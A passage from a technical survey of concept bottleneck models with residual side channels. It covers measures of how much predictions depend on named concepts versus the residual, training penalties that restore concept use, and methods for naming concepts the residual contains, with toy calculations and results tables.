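The most accurate versions of these designs had low scores when training rewarded only accuracy. This is partly unavoidable on CelebA because the concepts leave information out. On MNIST-Addition, the neural hybrid and the concept embedding model could in principle have computed every sum from the digit concepts, but they still relied heavily on their side channels. A task loss rewards a correct answer equally whether it comes from the concepts or the side channel. Some of the disagreement may also come from the averaged replacement vectors, which could differ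 from the vectors a neural label predictor was trained on.

The linear hybrid, DCR and CMR had a worse trade-off on MNIST-Addition because their label predictors were too simple to add digits in bottleneck mode. They were either accurate but almost wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but inaccurate. For CMR, this came from the weakness in rule learning described earlier.

The linear hybrid's weights show its dependence on the side channel directly. On CelebA, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed neurons. A reader can see that a neuron called z11 led the model to classify a face as young, but not which features of the face the neuron responded to.

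### Scrambling one channel at a time

An SIS below 1 shows that removing the side channel changes some predictions, but not whether the named concepts have any influence while the side channel is working. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tests this by giving the model another image's concepts. A companion test gives the model a random residual. The table shows the accuracy of hybrids trained without any penalty on the residual, averaged over three runs.

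| Dataset | Normal use | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CUB, labels for each image | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| CUB, majority-vote labels | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Knee x-rays | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |

The concepts for CIFAR-100 are its 20 superclasses, each containing five of the 100 classes. The superclass provides about 65% of the information needed to pick the class. Yet giving the model a random superclass lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, so the residual must have also encoded the superclass.

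Rising accuracy after concept corrections can mislead, because a model can gain from them and still depend mostly on its residual. On CUB with majority-vote labels, true concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy by 14 points. Random concepts lowered it by only 4 points, while a random residual lowered it by 75. A plain bottleneck on the same data fell to 2% accuracy with random concepts. One possible explanation is that the hybrid's concepts determine the prediction when the residual leaves the class uncertain and have little effect otherwise.

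Interpreting these drops also requires a baseline. On the knee x-rays, even the plain bottleneck was right 39% of the time with random concepts, because there are only four grades and some are more common than others. A drop from 72% to 67% is therefore a larger share of the possible drop than it would be on CUB.

### Measuring overlap

The scrambling tests measure behaviour, whereas overlap measures test whether the residual encodes the named concepts a second time. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) call this concept-residual overlap in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*. They measured both the overlap and how it affects the importance of the concepts and the success of corrections, and found significant overlap in standard hybrids across five datasets.

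The same group's 2023 benchmark used two overlap measures. Cross-correlation measures whether a concept and a residual dimension rise and fall together, but it detects only linear relationships. Suppose a residual dimension is 1 for garter snakes, −1 for zebras and 0 for unstriped animals, and the dataset has equal numbers of garter snakes and zebras. The dimension's average is 0 for both striped and unstriped animals, so its correlation with "striped" is 0. But a label predictor can still identify every striped animal from the dimension's absolute value.

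The mutual information I(C;R) between the concepts C and the residual R does detect this. In the example it is 1 bit, which is all the information in "striped". It is 0 only if C and R are independent.

The difficulty is estimating it. The 2023 benchmark uses a method called CLUB, which trains a network q(r|c) to predict the residual from the concepts. It then compares the average log-probability of each image's own residual with that of residuals from other images:

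estimate = average of log q(r|c) for matching pairs − average of log q(r|c) for random pairs.

CLUB is designed to give an upper bound, which can be far above the true value. If a yes/no residual copies "striped" correctly 99% of the time, the two share about 0.92 bits of information. Even with a perfectly trained q, CLUB's estimate is about 3.2 bits, more than the 1 bit a yes/no value can hold. The estimates are better suited to ranking similar models than to measuring how much information the residual repeats.

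The 2023 benchmark also tested how well each measure predicted accuracy after users corrected the concepts. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 8 to 32 dimensions, mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation between models, while cross-correlation accounted for at most 13%. The benchmark concludes that mutual information is the better predictor except for small residuals. Its CUB results support this less clearly, because cross-correlation predicted better at five of the seven residual sizes.

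Overlap is not always wasteful. If most scaly animals lack fur and "furry" is a named concept, a residual that carries only "scaly" will overlap with "furry" however the model is trained. Debot and Marra argue that removing overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for readable inputs. It is not sufficient because the scales-only residual in the toy task has no overlap with "striped" but still determines half of the decision.

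They use CMR to argue that it is not necessary. Suppose both attributes have names, the question is again whether an animal has exactly one of them, and the rulebook contains "striped and not scaly" and "scaly and not striped". For a zebra, the selector picks the rule that fits, and applying the whole rulebook gives the same answer, so the SIS can be 1. But the selector needs information about stripes and scales to pick the rule. Without it, the selector would pick at random, which would halve the model's accuracy on zebras and crocodiles.

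### Dividing the credit

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces a model design, CREAM, and a measure, Concept Channel Importance, of how much the model's concepts contribute compared with its side channel. In CREAM, the builder decides which concepts may influence which classes. For clothing, the concept "tops" connects to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and the side channel has to help separate the three. The measure works whichever connections the builder chooses.

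Concept Channel Importance builds on SAGE values, which divide a model's predictive success among its inputs using the same Shapley rule that ConceptSHAP uses for completeness. The SAGE calculation withholds some inputs, replaces them with values from other examples, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Concept Channel Importance then compares the concepts' share of the credit with the side channel's, and a score above 0.5 means the concepts matter more.

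In the toy task, a model that receives neither the concept nor the residual has a loss of 2 bits. If the residual carries only "scaly", the concept and the residual each reduce the loss by one bit, whichever is added first, so the concept gets half of the credit. If the residual carries both attributes and the label predictor doesn't use the concept "striped", the residual reduces the loss by both bits and the concept gets no credit.

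The second result depends on how the calculation replaces the missing residual. If it draws the replacement from any photograph, "striped" gets no credit. If it draws only from photographs with the same value for "striped", the replacement will contain the correct information about stripes. "Striped" then gets a quarter of the credit for information that the model took from the residual, even though the model ignores the concept.

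The meaning of the 0.5 threshold also depends on the concept list. The scales-only model uses its concept as much as a fully accurate model can, yet it only just reaches 0.5. In the idealised CelebA task, the six named attributes would get 0.75 of the credit, but the SIS could not exceed 0.25. These two numbers differ for the same reason that the two completeness scores differed on that task.

CREAM's evaluation also includes permutation importance, which shuffles the concepts or the side channel across test inputs and measures the drop in performance. This is much the same as the scrambling tests.

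The table shows the measures for four toy models, all 100% accurate. The drops are in percentage points, and the credit is calculated by assuming that missing values come from any photograph.

| Model | Overlap | SIS | Drop with random concepts | Drop with random residual | Concepts' share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual carries scales; concept supplies stripes | 0 bits | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
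| Residual carries both; concept still supplies stripes | 1 bit | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Residual carries both; model ignores the concept | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Both concepts named; residual outvotes them | 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

In the last model, the concepts give one point to the animal they indicate, and the residual gives three points to the animal it indicates. Replacing the residual with its mean gives every animal the same 0.75 points, so the concepts determine the prediction, which stays correct, and the SIS is a perfect 1. But in normal use the residual's three points always outweigh the concepts' one, so a user who changed both concepts would not change the prediction.

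Debot and Marra write that minimising reliance on the side channel entails extensive use of the concepts. The outvoting model is a counterexample if reliance is measured by SIS, because the score shows only that the concepts could have produced the same answers. Builders who report an SIS should also report how much accuracy drops when the concepts are replaced with random ones. This takes one more pass through the test set and would reveal that the outvoting model makes little use of its concepts.

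## Training a model to keep using its concepts

Ordinary training does little to make a model with a side channel use its named concepts. Researchers have tried several ways to correct this. Some make the answer depend on corrected concepts, some remove copies of the concepts from the residual, and some discourage any use of the side channel. The last approach can greatly reduce accuracy when concepts are missing.

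### Task loss with every concept corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual loss, so that training minimises

task loss + λ × concept loss + μ × task loss with every concept corrected,

where μ is a weight that the builder picks. To compute the new term, the training code replaces every concept's value with its true label, leaves the residual as it is and runs the label predictor a second time. For a concept embedding model, this made training about 10% longer. In a scalar bottleneck, a very large μ amounts to independent training.

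Suppose the toy model's residual contains "scaly" and a copy of its estimate of "striped". The estimate is wrong on 10% of training photographs, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. If the label predictor uses the copy, the task loss is about 0.47 bits with or without a correction. If it uses the named concept, the loss is about 0.47 bits in normal use and close to 0 after a correction. With μ = 5, the total task loss is about 2.8 bits using the copy and 0.47 bits using the named concept, so training strongly favours the named concept.

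This advantage comes entirely from the photographs the model gets wrong. If the copy were right on every training photograph, both versions would have a loss of 0 and the new term could not distinguish between them.

The main experiment used CUB with 22 concepts and a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed dimensions, a design that had not responded to corrections under ordinary training. With μ = 5, it responded strongly to them. Its accuracy without corrections was 73.31%, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained scalar model, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the scalar model with all 22 concepts corrected. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the scalar model.

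Missing concepts probably explain only part of the 26-point gap. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier given the true values of 22 concepts does better than either model. The scalar model therefore probably lost much of its accuracy by predicting concepts incorrectly. The hybrid's residual can compensate for those errors as well as supply information missing from the concept list.

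The same term made five other designs more responsive on this task: two jointly trained scalar models, post-hoc models with and without a residual, and a concept embedding model trained without RandInt. They often lost no task or concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 for each design and kept the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on separate validation images.

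He then repeated the test on four more tasks:

- all 312 CUB attributes, many of them noisy
- CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts
- the animal dataset with 9 of its 85 concepts
- SUN, a set of photographs of 717 kinds of scene, with 102 concepts

Hybrids and concept embedding models also became highly responsive on these tasks. With nine animal concepts, even a jointly trained scalar model beat the independent one in normal use. But the joint model's accuracy dropped at first when concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote the extra information in that concept's value.

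SUN has only about 20 images per class, so a large residual can memorise the training set. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the residual's neurons during training. This fits the toy calculation, because the new term has no mistakes to act on once the training set is memorised.

### Practising with partial corrections

The fully corrected loss covers only the case where every concept is right, but most users will correct only a few. A 2023 forerunner, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), trains on sequences of corrections. It learns a policy for choosing which concepts to ask a user about, and samples corrections from it during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the IntCEM work, considers its loss terms closer to his 2026 loss than RandInt is.

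IntCEM is also fairly accurate without interventions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies with all 112 CUB concepts of 75.9% for IntCEM, 71.8% for ProbCBM and 70.8% for a jointly trained scalar model.

Res-SCBM adapts the fully corrected loss to a residual that changes when a user corrects a concept. During training, it inserts the true concepts, updates the residual to match them and then computes the loss. The label predictor is therefore trained on the combination of values it will receive after a full correction. The researchers report that corrections remained effective for residuals of different sizes.

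### Why the corrected loss might work

A short proof shows what the loss achieves in theory. If R is the residual and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of the corrected loss is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known, which training can't change. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the second term, the information that the residual adds. In the toy task, the first term is 1 bit. A residual that carries "scaly" removes that uncertainty, but so does one that carries the whole class. The proof shows that the loss encourages the residual to supply the information the concepts lack, but not that the label predictor will use the concepts for the rest.

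Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this second effect comes from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several would work. The concept loss already forces the model to represent stripes once. A model that uses this representation only needs its residual to encode scales, whereas one that doesn't use it has to encode stripes a second time. Using the representation is arguably simpler, so training should find that solution more easily.

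He supports this with a network trained without any concept loss. He chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and, during training, overwrote their values with the true concept labels whenever he computed the corrected loss. The network's other neurons could still carry any information. Even so, the network became responsive to corrections, and the chosen neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%.

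This is good evidence that the corrected loss draws information about a concept into the neuron being corrected. It is weaker evidence for simplicity bias, because a simpler mechanism could produce the same result. The label predictor learns from the overwritten values which classes go with a 1 in each neuron. The ordinary task loss then pushes the neuron towards 1 for images of those classes, and so towards representing the concept.

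### Removing copies of the concepts

An older approach penalises the residual for repeating the named concepts. In 2023, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* compared three ways of doing this. All its models use semi-independent training, in which the label predictor receives true concept values and the task loss updates the residual but not the concept encoder.

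For a hybrid, this is the same as training on the fully corrected task loss alone, so the results for the hybrid without a penalty are a check on that loss. On CIFAR-100 and on CUB with majority-vote labels, that hybrid did better with true concepts but only slightly worse with random ones. A model can thus be trained with corrected concepts throughout, respond to them, and still rely mostly on the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments used only correct values, so they can't rule this out for his hybrids.

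The three methods work as follows:

- **Decorrelation** adds a loss equal to the sum of the squared covariances between concepts and residual dimensions. As printed, the formula skips pairs with the same index, such as the first concept and the first residual dimension, which is probably a slip.
- **Whitening** adds no loss. It transforms the concepts and residual together in each batch of images so that no two dimensions are correlated. The researchers stop the calculation early, for example after two rounds, because complete whitening can destabilise training.
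- **Mutual-information minimisation** alternates between two steps. It trains a network to predict the residual from the concepts, then trains the residual to lower the CLUB estimate of their shared information.

The first two remove only linear relationships, while the third can also remove nonlinear ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy over three runs when the researchers added the mutual-information penalty to a hybrid.

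| Dataset | Normal use | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60% → 60% | 72% → 83% | 59% → 8% | 2% → 11% |
| CUB, labels for each image | 76% → 73% | 77% → 75% | 74% → 54% | 2% → 5% |
| CUB, majority-vote labels | 79% → 76% | 93% → 96% | 75% → 19% | 4% → 44% |
| Knee x-rays | 72% → 67% | 78% → 94% | 67% → 40% | 46% → 66% |

The clearest success was on CIFAR-100. The model trained with the mutual-information penalty was as accurate as before in normal use, gained far more from being given the correct superclass, and failed almost completely when given a random one. Both linear methods, by contrast, still reached 59% accuracy with random superclasses. With the penalty, accuracy with true superclasses also kept rising as the residual grew, whereas without it accuracy peaked at about two residual dimensions and then fell.

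The penalty lowered accuracy by three to five points on the other datasets. On the knee x-rays, the penalised hybrid was less accurate than a plain bottleneck, which reached 69%. The ten x-ray concepts are nearly complete, so a residual could add little.

On CUB with concept labels for each image, the penalty made the model depend more on concepts that don't predict the species well. A plain bottleneck given the true concept labels reached only 37% accuracy. The benchmark's conclusion is that separating the residual from such concepts only hurts. A builder should therefore check that the concepts are useful before forcing a model to use them.

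On CUB with majority-vote labels, whitening matched the mutual-information penalty's 96% accuracy with true concepts and kept 79% accuracy in normal use. But its accuracy with random concepts was 60%, compared with 19% for the penalty, so it left far more of the answer in the residual.

Zabounidis and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to five datasets: CelebA, CIFAR-100, an animal dataset called AA2, CUB and the knee x-rays. They report that reducing mutual information restored the model's reliance on its concepts and made corrections more robust without reducing accuracy, whereas in 2023 the penalty had worsened performance on three of four tasks.

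In the toy task, the model can reach 100% accuracy whether the residual carries both attributes or only "scaly". A residual that carries both shares 1 bit of information with "striped", while one that carries only "scaly" shares none, so even a small penalty on this overlap favours the second. The label predictor then has to get stripes from the named concept.

However, zero overlap doesn't guarantee that corrections help. A residual that records whether "striped" and "scaly" differ also shares no information with "striped", because the two attributes differ in half of the striped animals and half of the unstriped ones. This code made a model classify a zebra as a garter snake after a correction. Semi-independent training discourages this code because the label predictor always receives the true value of "striped". If the residual network detects stripes incorrectly, its code doesn't match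 that value, and the resulting wrong label raises the task loss. A residual that records only scales avoids this problem.

### Dropping the side channel at random

CREAM, the design in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, switches off the whole side channel with probability p during training. When the channel is off, the label predictor has only the concepts as input, so it must learn to use them. A user can also switch off the side channel after training to get a prediction based only on concepts.

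The design also limits the side channel to one number per class, and each number can affect only its own class. A frozen image network produces features, and a learned layer splits them between the concepts and the side channel. The builder specifies which concepts may influence which classes and supplies a graph of which concepts may influence each other. The model sets all other connections to zero.

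With dropout, the average task loss is

p × loss from the concepts alone + (1 − p) × loss with the side channel.

In the toy task, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit with "striped" alone and 0 with scales added. A model that uses both therefore has an average loss of p bits. A model that doesn't use "striped" has a loss of 2 bits whenever the side channel is off, so its average is 2p. Dropout favours the first model but doesn't penalise it for using scales the rest of the time, so accuracy can stay at 100% even when p is close to 1.

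Results on real data were similar. The experiments covered dropout rates up to 0.99, and the final models used the highest. The table compares the final models with an ordinary network and with a linear classifier given the true concepts. The last column is Concept Channel Importance, the concepts' share of the credit for the model's predictions.

| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | CREAM | True concepts only | Concepts' share |
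|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete list | 8 | 92.7% | 92.4% | 60.0% | 0.80 |
| Clothing, complete list | 11 | 92.7% | 92.4% | 100% | 0.94 |
| CUB | 112 | 74.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 0.96 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 7 | 78.1% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 0.98 |

Only the first row really tests the side channel, because in the others the true concepts predict the label better than an ordinary network does. In that row, the eight concepts sort ten kinds of clothing into six groups, so a classifier given only the group is right 60% of the time. A version of CREAM reached 57.4% accuracy without its side channel.

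The side channel seems mainly to fill this gap. Shuffling it between images lowered accuracy by 35 points, close to the 32 points by which the full model exceeds the concepts' limit. Shuffling the concepts lowered accuracy by 59 points. For concepts to matter more than the side channel by this measure, the dropout rate had to reach about 0.75 with the incomplete list but only about 0.3 with the complete one.

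CREAM did less well on CUB. It predicted 86.9% of concept values correctly, compared with 95.2% for the autoregressive design of Havasi and colleagues, and the researchers suspect that their graph of bird concepts doesn't match the real dependencies. Even with every concept corrected, CREAM's accuracy stayed below the 100% that a linear classifier reaches with the same values, a gap the researchers attribute to the side channel.

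Dropout ensures that the concepts can produce an answer on their own, but it doesn't ensure that they influence the answer when the side channel is on. In the toy model where the residual outweighs the concepts, the concepts alone already give the right answer, so dropout would probably change little.

### Penalising disagreement with bottleneck mode

Debot and Marra instead penalise a model directly whenever its side channel changes the answer. In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, training maximises

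log-probability of the right label + α × log-probability of the right concepts − β × disagreement,

where disagreement is the distance between the answers in default mode and in bottleneck mode. They call this SIS regularization. Unlike the SIS itself, the penalty compares all the probabilities, so it also discourages a side channel that changes the model's confidence without changing its answer.

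The toy task shows what happens as β rises. Suppose that "striped" is always correct and the residual can identify scales perfectly. Disagreement is the total variation distance, one of the measures Debot and Marra suggest, which here is the amount of probability that moves between the two possible animals. In bottleneck mode, the model gives each animal 0.5. If it gives the right animal a probability q in default mode, the disagreement is q − 0.5, and training minimises

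−ln q + β × (q − 0.5).

The best value of q is 1 when β is below 1, 1/β when β is between 1 and 2, and 0.5 when β is above 2.

| β | Probability of the right animal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 or more | 0.5 | 50% |

A weak penalty preserves accuracy and still discourages using the residual for information the concepts already supply. If the residual supplied stripes as well as scales, bottleneck mode would give each of the four animals a probability of 0.25, and the disagreement would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. So with β at 1 or less, training produces the same model as removing overlap does. A strong penalty also stops the model from using the information about scales, which only the residual can supply. On real tasks, accuracy should decline more gradually as the penalty grows, since missing information matters more for some images than for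 others.

Debot and Marra trained each design with twelve penalty weights from 0.0001 to 5 and plotted accuracy against SIS. The penalty made all the designs more independent of their side channels, and a builder could trade accuracy against independence by choosing the weight. On the digit-addition task, where the concepts are complete, the neural hybrid and the concept embedding model reached high accuracy with almost no use of the side channel. On CelebA, where concepts are missing, the most independent models were less accurate. Models trained with the penalty also responded better to corrected concepts.

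One comparison on CelebA suggests that the first gains in SIS can come with little loss of accuracy. The most accurate linear hybrid trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, against 84.94% for the most accurate one without it. In the penalised model, the largest weights for "young" belonged to named concepts such as "gray hair" instead of unnamed neurons. But choosing the most accurate penalised model probably favours a weak penalty, so we can't infer from the 0.19-point difference how much accuracy a model would lose at a high SIS.

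Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two other methods, using the neural hybrid on CelebA. One was CREAM-style dropout, which set the side channel to 0 for whole batches. It raised SIS only as far as it could without losing accuracy, as the toy calculation for dropout would predict. The other was detached training, in which a separate predictor learns to be accurate using only the concepts, and the side channel adds a second score. This raised SIS only slightly, which isn't surprising, because a good concept predictor doesn't limit how far the side channel can change its answer.

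The comparison may be somewhat unfair to dropout, which trains a model with a vector of zeros in place of the side-channel vector. If Debot and Marra tested the dropout model with the average side-channel vector, as they did other models trained without their penalty, some of the disagreement could come from the unfamiliar input. Testing each model with the replacement used in its training would settle this.

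The penalty also can't guarantee that concepts influence normal predictions. Without its residual, the outvoting model is right but much less confident, so the penalty detects a difference that SIS misses. But training could remove most of this difference by multiplying the points from both the concepts and the residual by ten. With or without the residual, the model would then be almost certain of the same answer, and the residual would still determine the prediction whenever it disagreed with the concepts. The test with random concepts is therefore still necessary after training with this penalty.

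### Limiting information in the concept values

The remedies so far address what happens beside the concepts. Information-bottleneck regularization, introduced by Galliamov and colleagues, addresses leakage in the concept layer itself. It applies the information-bottleneck principle, which StaticCEM also uses, to the concept values. Training minimises

task loss + concept loss + β × I(X;C),

where I(X;C) here is the information that the predicted concept values contain about the input. One version estimates this quantity directly. The other replaces it with a bound that uses the concept loss and the entropy of the concept predictions. Neither requires new labels or a different architecture.

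The leaky scalar model from the toy task shows how the penalty works. Its value for "striped" identifies all four animals, so it contains 2 bits of information about the photograph, counting only which animal it shows. The task and concept losses are both 0, so the total loss is 2β. A clean value contains 1 bit but leaves a task loss of 1 bit, so its total is 1 + β. This is lower than 2β once β exceeds 1, so training then leads to the clean value, and accuracy falls to 50%. Once β exceeds 2, training leads to a constant value, which contains no information about stripes but has a lower total loss of 3.

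The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues avoids this last risk, because it applies only to information beyond the concept's label.

Galliamov and colleagues added both versions to seven models and compared each with the original. On CUB, accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. IntCEM improved from 75.9% to 77.8% with the better version, still well below an ordinary network's 91.9%. On aPY, a dataset of object photographs, a jointly trained scalar model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.6%.

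According to the abstract, the regularized models consistently outperform the originals, but the results on the animal dataset don't support this. Accuracy fell in 7 of 14 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 1. Most differences were below one point. The researchers also report less leakage and more effective corrections.

The rise in accuracy is surprising, because the toy model loses accuracy when its leakage disappears. The concept lists for CUB and the animal dataset are complete, so removing leakage from the concept values need not remove information the task requires. The penalty may also reduce overfitting, as the researchers predict on theoretical grounds. The experiments don't test incomplete lists, where any loss of accuracy should be larger.

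In a hybrid CBM, this method would leave the residual unrestricted. Information that the penalty removes from the concept values could move into the residual, so a builder would still need one of the other remedies to control how the model uses it.

### Choosing a remedy

The tests from the previous two stages can guide the choice of training method. The fully corrected loss is the easiest starting point because it works with nearly any design and adds little training time. If replacing the concepts with random values still hardly reduces accuracy, a mutual-information penalty is the natural addition. A strong SIS penalty makes most sense when the concepts are nearly complete, or when it would be unacceptable for an answer to depend on information outside the named concepts.

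| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts don't change the answer | The label predictor relies on the residual | Fully corrected task loss | About 10% more training time for a CEM |
| Correct concepts help, but random ones hardly hurt | The residual repeats the concepts | Mutual-information penalty | Up to 5 points of accuracy in the 2023 tests |
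| The model fails without its side channel, although the concepts are sufficient | The concepts never had to work alone | Side-channel dropout | The side channel may still outvote the concepts |
| SIS is well below the limit set by the concept list | The model uses its side channel more than it needs to | SIS penalty with a moderate weight | Large loss of accuracy if the weight is too high |
| Corrections help little when there are few images per class | The residual has memorised the training set | Fully corrected loss with dropout on the residual | Less capacity for missing information |
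| A concept's value reveals the class or other concepts | Leakage within the concept layer | Information-bottleneck penalty | May remove information that the task needs |
| SIS is low and the list is incomplete | The task needs information that has no name | More concept labels | Annotation |
| SIS is low, but the list is complete | The label predictor may be too simple | A more expressive label predictor | A formula that is harder to read |

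## Finding and naming the concepts a residual contains

If a residual improves accuracy, it may contain properties that a person could name. A developer who finds such a property can add it to the concept list, which makes the side channel less necessary. Finding one requires identifying a direction in the residual that affects the answer and checking that a proposed name describes it. Published methods are much better at suggesting names than at checking them.

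### Recovering concepts that training left out

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck contains concepts that nobody labelled during training. They trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM, each with a bottleneck of 448 numbers, on 28 randomly chosen concepts from CUB's 112. For each of the other 84, they fitted a probe, which is a linear classifier, to predict the concept from the whole bottleneck. The probes averaged 94.33% accuracy on the CEM and 91.83% on the hybrid over five runs.

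The CEM's probes therefore made 31% fewer mistakes. The paper gives no majority-class baseline (the accuracy of always predicting each concept's most common label), so it is harder to judge how much either model had learned about the withheld concepts.

The way researchers prepare CUB's labels gives a rough range for how often always answering "no" is right. If the concepts in each of the 28 groups are mutually exclusive, as the experiments assume, at most 28 of the 112 concepts can be true of any bird, so "no" is right at least 75% of the time. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that the usual preparation drops concepts found in fewer than 10 of the 200 species, so even for the rarest concept, "no" is right at most about 95% of the time.

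*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes 15 concept mistakes per CUB image as about as good as random guessing, because most labels are "no". With 112 concepts, 15 mistakes would mean 87% accuracy. The comparison is a passing remark, not a measured baseline, but it suggests that accuracy above 90% may be only slightly better than guessing.

| Assumed baseline | Baseline mistakes avoided, CEM | Baseline mistakes avoided, hybrid |
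|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 67% |
| 87% | 56% | 37% |
| 91% | 37% | 9% |

The true baseline takes a few lines of code to compute from the labels. Reporting AUC as well would help, because a model can't raise it by answering "no" to everything. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on labels for individual images, a jointly trained bottleneck had a concept accuracy of 80.2% but an AUC of only 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). A model restricted to small image patches had a lower accuracy (74.8%) but a higher AUC (70.2%).

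Average accuracy also doesn't show how mistakes are spread over images. If two concepts are each predicted correctly on 90% of images, both could be correct on anywhere from 80% to 90% of them. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which extracts concepts from trained networks, therefore also reports the share of images with at least a given number of wrong concepts. A quarter of its CUB test images had four or more wrong concepts.

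Another problem with the 2022 result is that majority-vote labels are the same for every image of a species, so a probe can predict a withheld concept by recognising the species. The CEM classified 76.8% of images correctly, and on those images, looking up the labels of the species it named would get every withheld concept right. To match the probes' overall accuracy of 94.33%, the lookup would need to get only about 76% of the concepts right on the remaining images, which seems likely because similar species share many labels.

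The vectors also appear to encode species, since the nearest neighbours of a test image for "has white wings" tended to be birds of the same type. The experiment shows that the bottlenecks contain enough information to predict many withheld labels, but not that they represent a withheld property, such as breast colour, separately from the species. Probing with per-image labels would be a better test of this.

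### Replacing unnamed vectors with named concepts

A probe needs labels for the concept it looks for, so it can't suggest a concept that nobody has thought of. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a large list of words instead. Their model, Res-CBM, uses the vision-language model CLIP to compare images with words. It works as follows:

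1. Build a candidate bank of nouns and adjectives from existing descriptions of photographs. The base list contains the candidates that are either in a general concept library or related to the class names in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.
2. Compute each concept's value as the similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of the concept's name.
3. Add a few vectors with random starting values and compute their values in the same way. These vectors are the residual. The class score is the sum of one linear score from the concepts and another from the residual.
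4. Update the model twice for each batch of images. The first update trains the concept scores to predict the class alone. The second freezes them and trains the residual to supply what is missing.
5. Remove one residual vector and add a new vector to the named side. The new vector starts at the average of the base concepts' embeddings, plus noise. Training makes it useful for the task and pulls it towards words in the candidate bank.
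6. Repeat step 5 until no residual vectors remain.

The pull towards words comes from the loss

1 − average of the M highest similarities between the new vector and the candidate bank.

Suppose the new vector in the toy task has similarities of 0.9 with "scaly", 0.8 with "rough", 0.7 with "shiny", 0.6 with "wet" and 0.5 with "green". With M = 5, the average is 0.7 and the loss is 0.3. Shang and colleagues found that M = 5 worked well. With fewer words, the vector tended to converge on one too early, and with more, it shifted back and forth between them. They gave this loss a weight of 0.1. At much lower weights, the discovered vectors did not closely resemble any candidate.

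Step 5 replaces the removed vector with a new one that starts from a different point and learns to compensate for the removal. The new vector's name therefore describes a useful addition to the list, which may differ from what the removed vector represented.

The method as described also doesn't replace the learned vector with the exact embedding of its name. A vector named "scaly" could therefore be useful partly because of how it differs from the embedding of "scaly". A builder can check this by substituting the word's embedding for the learned vector and measuring how much accuracy falls.

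### What the added concepts contribute

Shang and colleagues compared Res-CBM with other models that use the same CLIP image network. They also proposed a measure called Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE):

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept).

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Concepts | CUE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Concepts | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
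| Post-hoc CBM | 80.4% | 175 | 5.11 | 53.8% | 440 | 1.36 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 87.6% | 175 | – | 66.8% | 440 | – |
| Label-free CBM | 86.8% | 143 | 5.06 | 67.5% | 892 | 0.63 |
| Res-CBM | 88.0% | 247 | 5.09 | 67.9% | 387 | 2.54 |
| Linear classifier on the embedding | 88.6% | – | – | 70.0% | – | – |

Res-CBM added 10 concepts to its base list on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100. It was slightly more accurate than the post-hoc model with an unnamed residual, and it came within about two points of an unrestricted linear classifier. The simple post-hoc model had a marginally higher CUE than Res-CBM on CIFAR-10, despite being almost eight points less accurate. Res-CBM's printed CUE of 2.54 on CIFAR-100 fits 382 concepts, whereas the formula gives 2.51 with 387.

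At a given accuracy, CUE is higher for shorter lists of shorter words, whatever the words mean. In the toy task, "striped" alone gives 50% accuracy and a CUE of 10,000 × 0.5 / 7 = 714. Adding "scaly" raises accuracy to 100% and CUE to 10,000 / 12 = 833. Naming the second concept "z1" instead of "scaly" would raise CUE to 10,000 / 9 = 1,111.

Comparing results before and after discovery is more informative. The supervised bottleneck in the table below uses the datasets' own concept labels, while Res-CBM uses only words and CLIP.

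| Images | Res-CBM before | Res-CBM after | Supervised bottleneck | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| CUB birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% |

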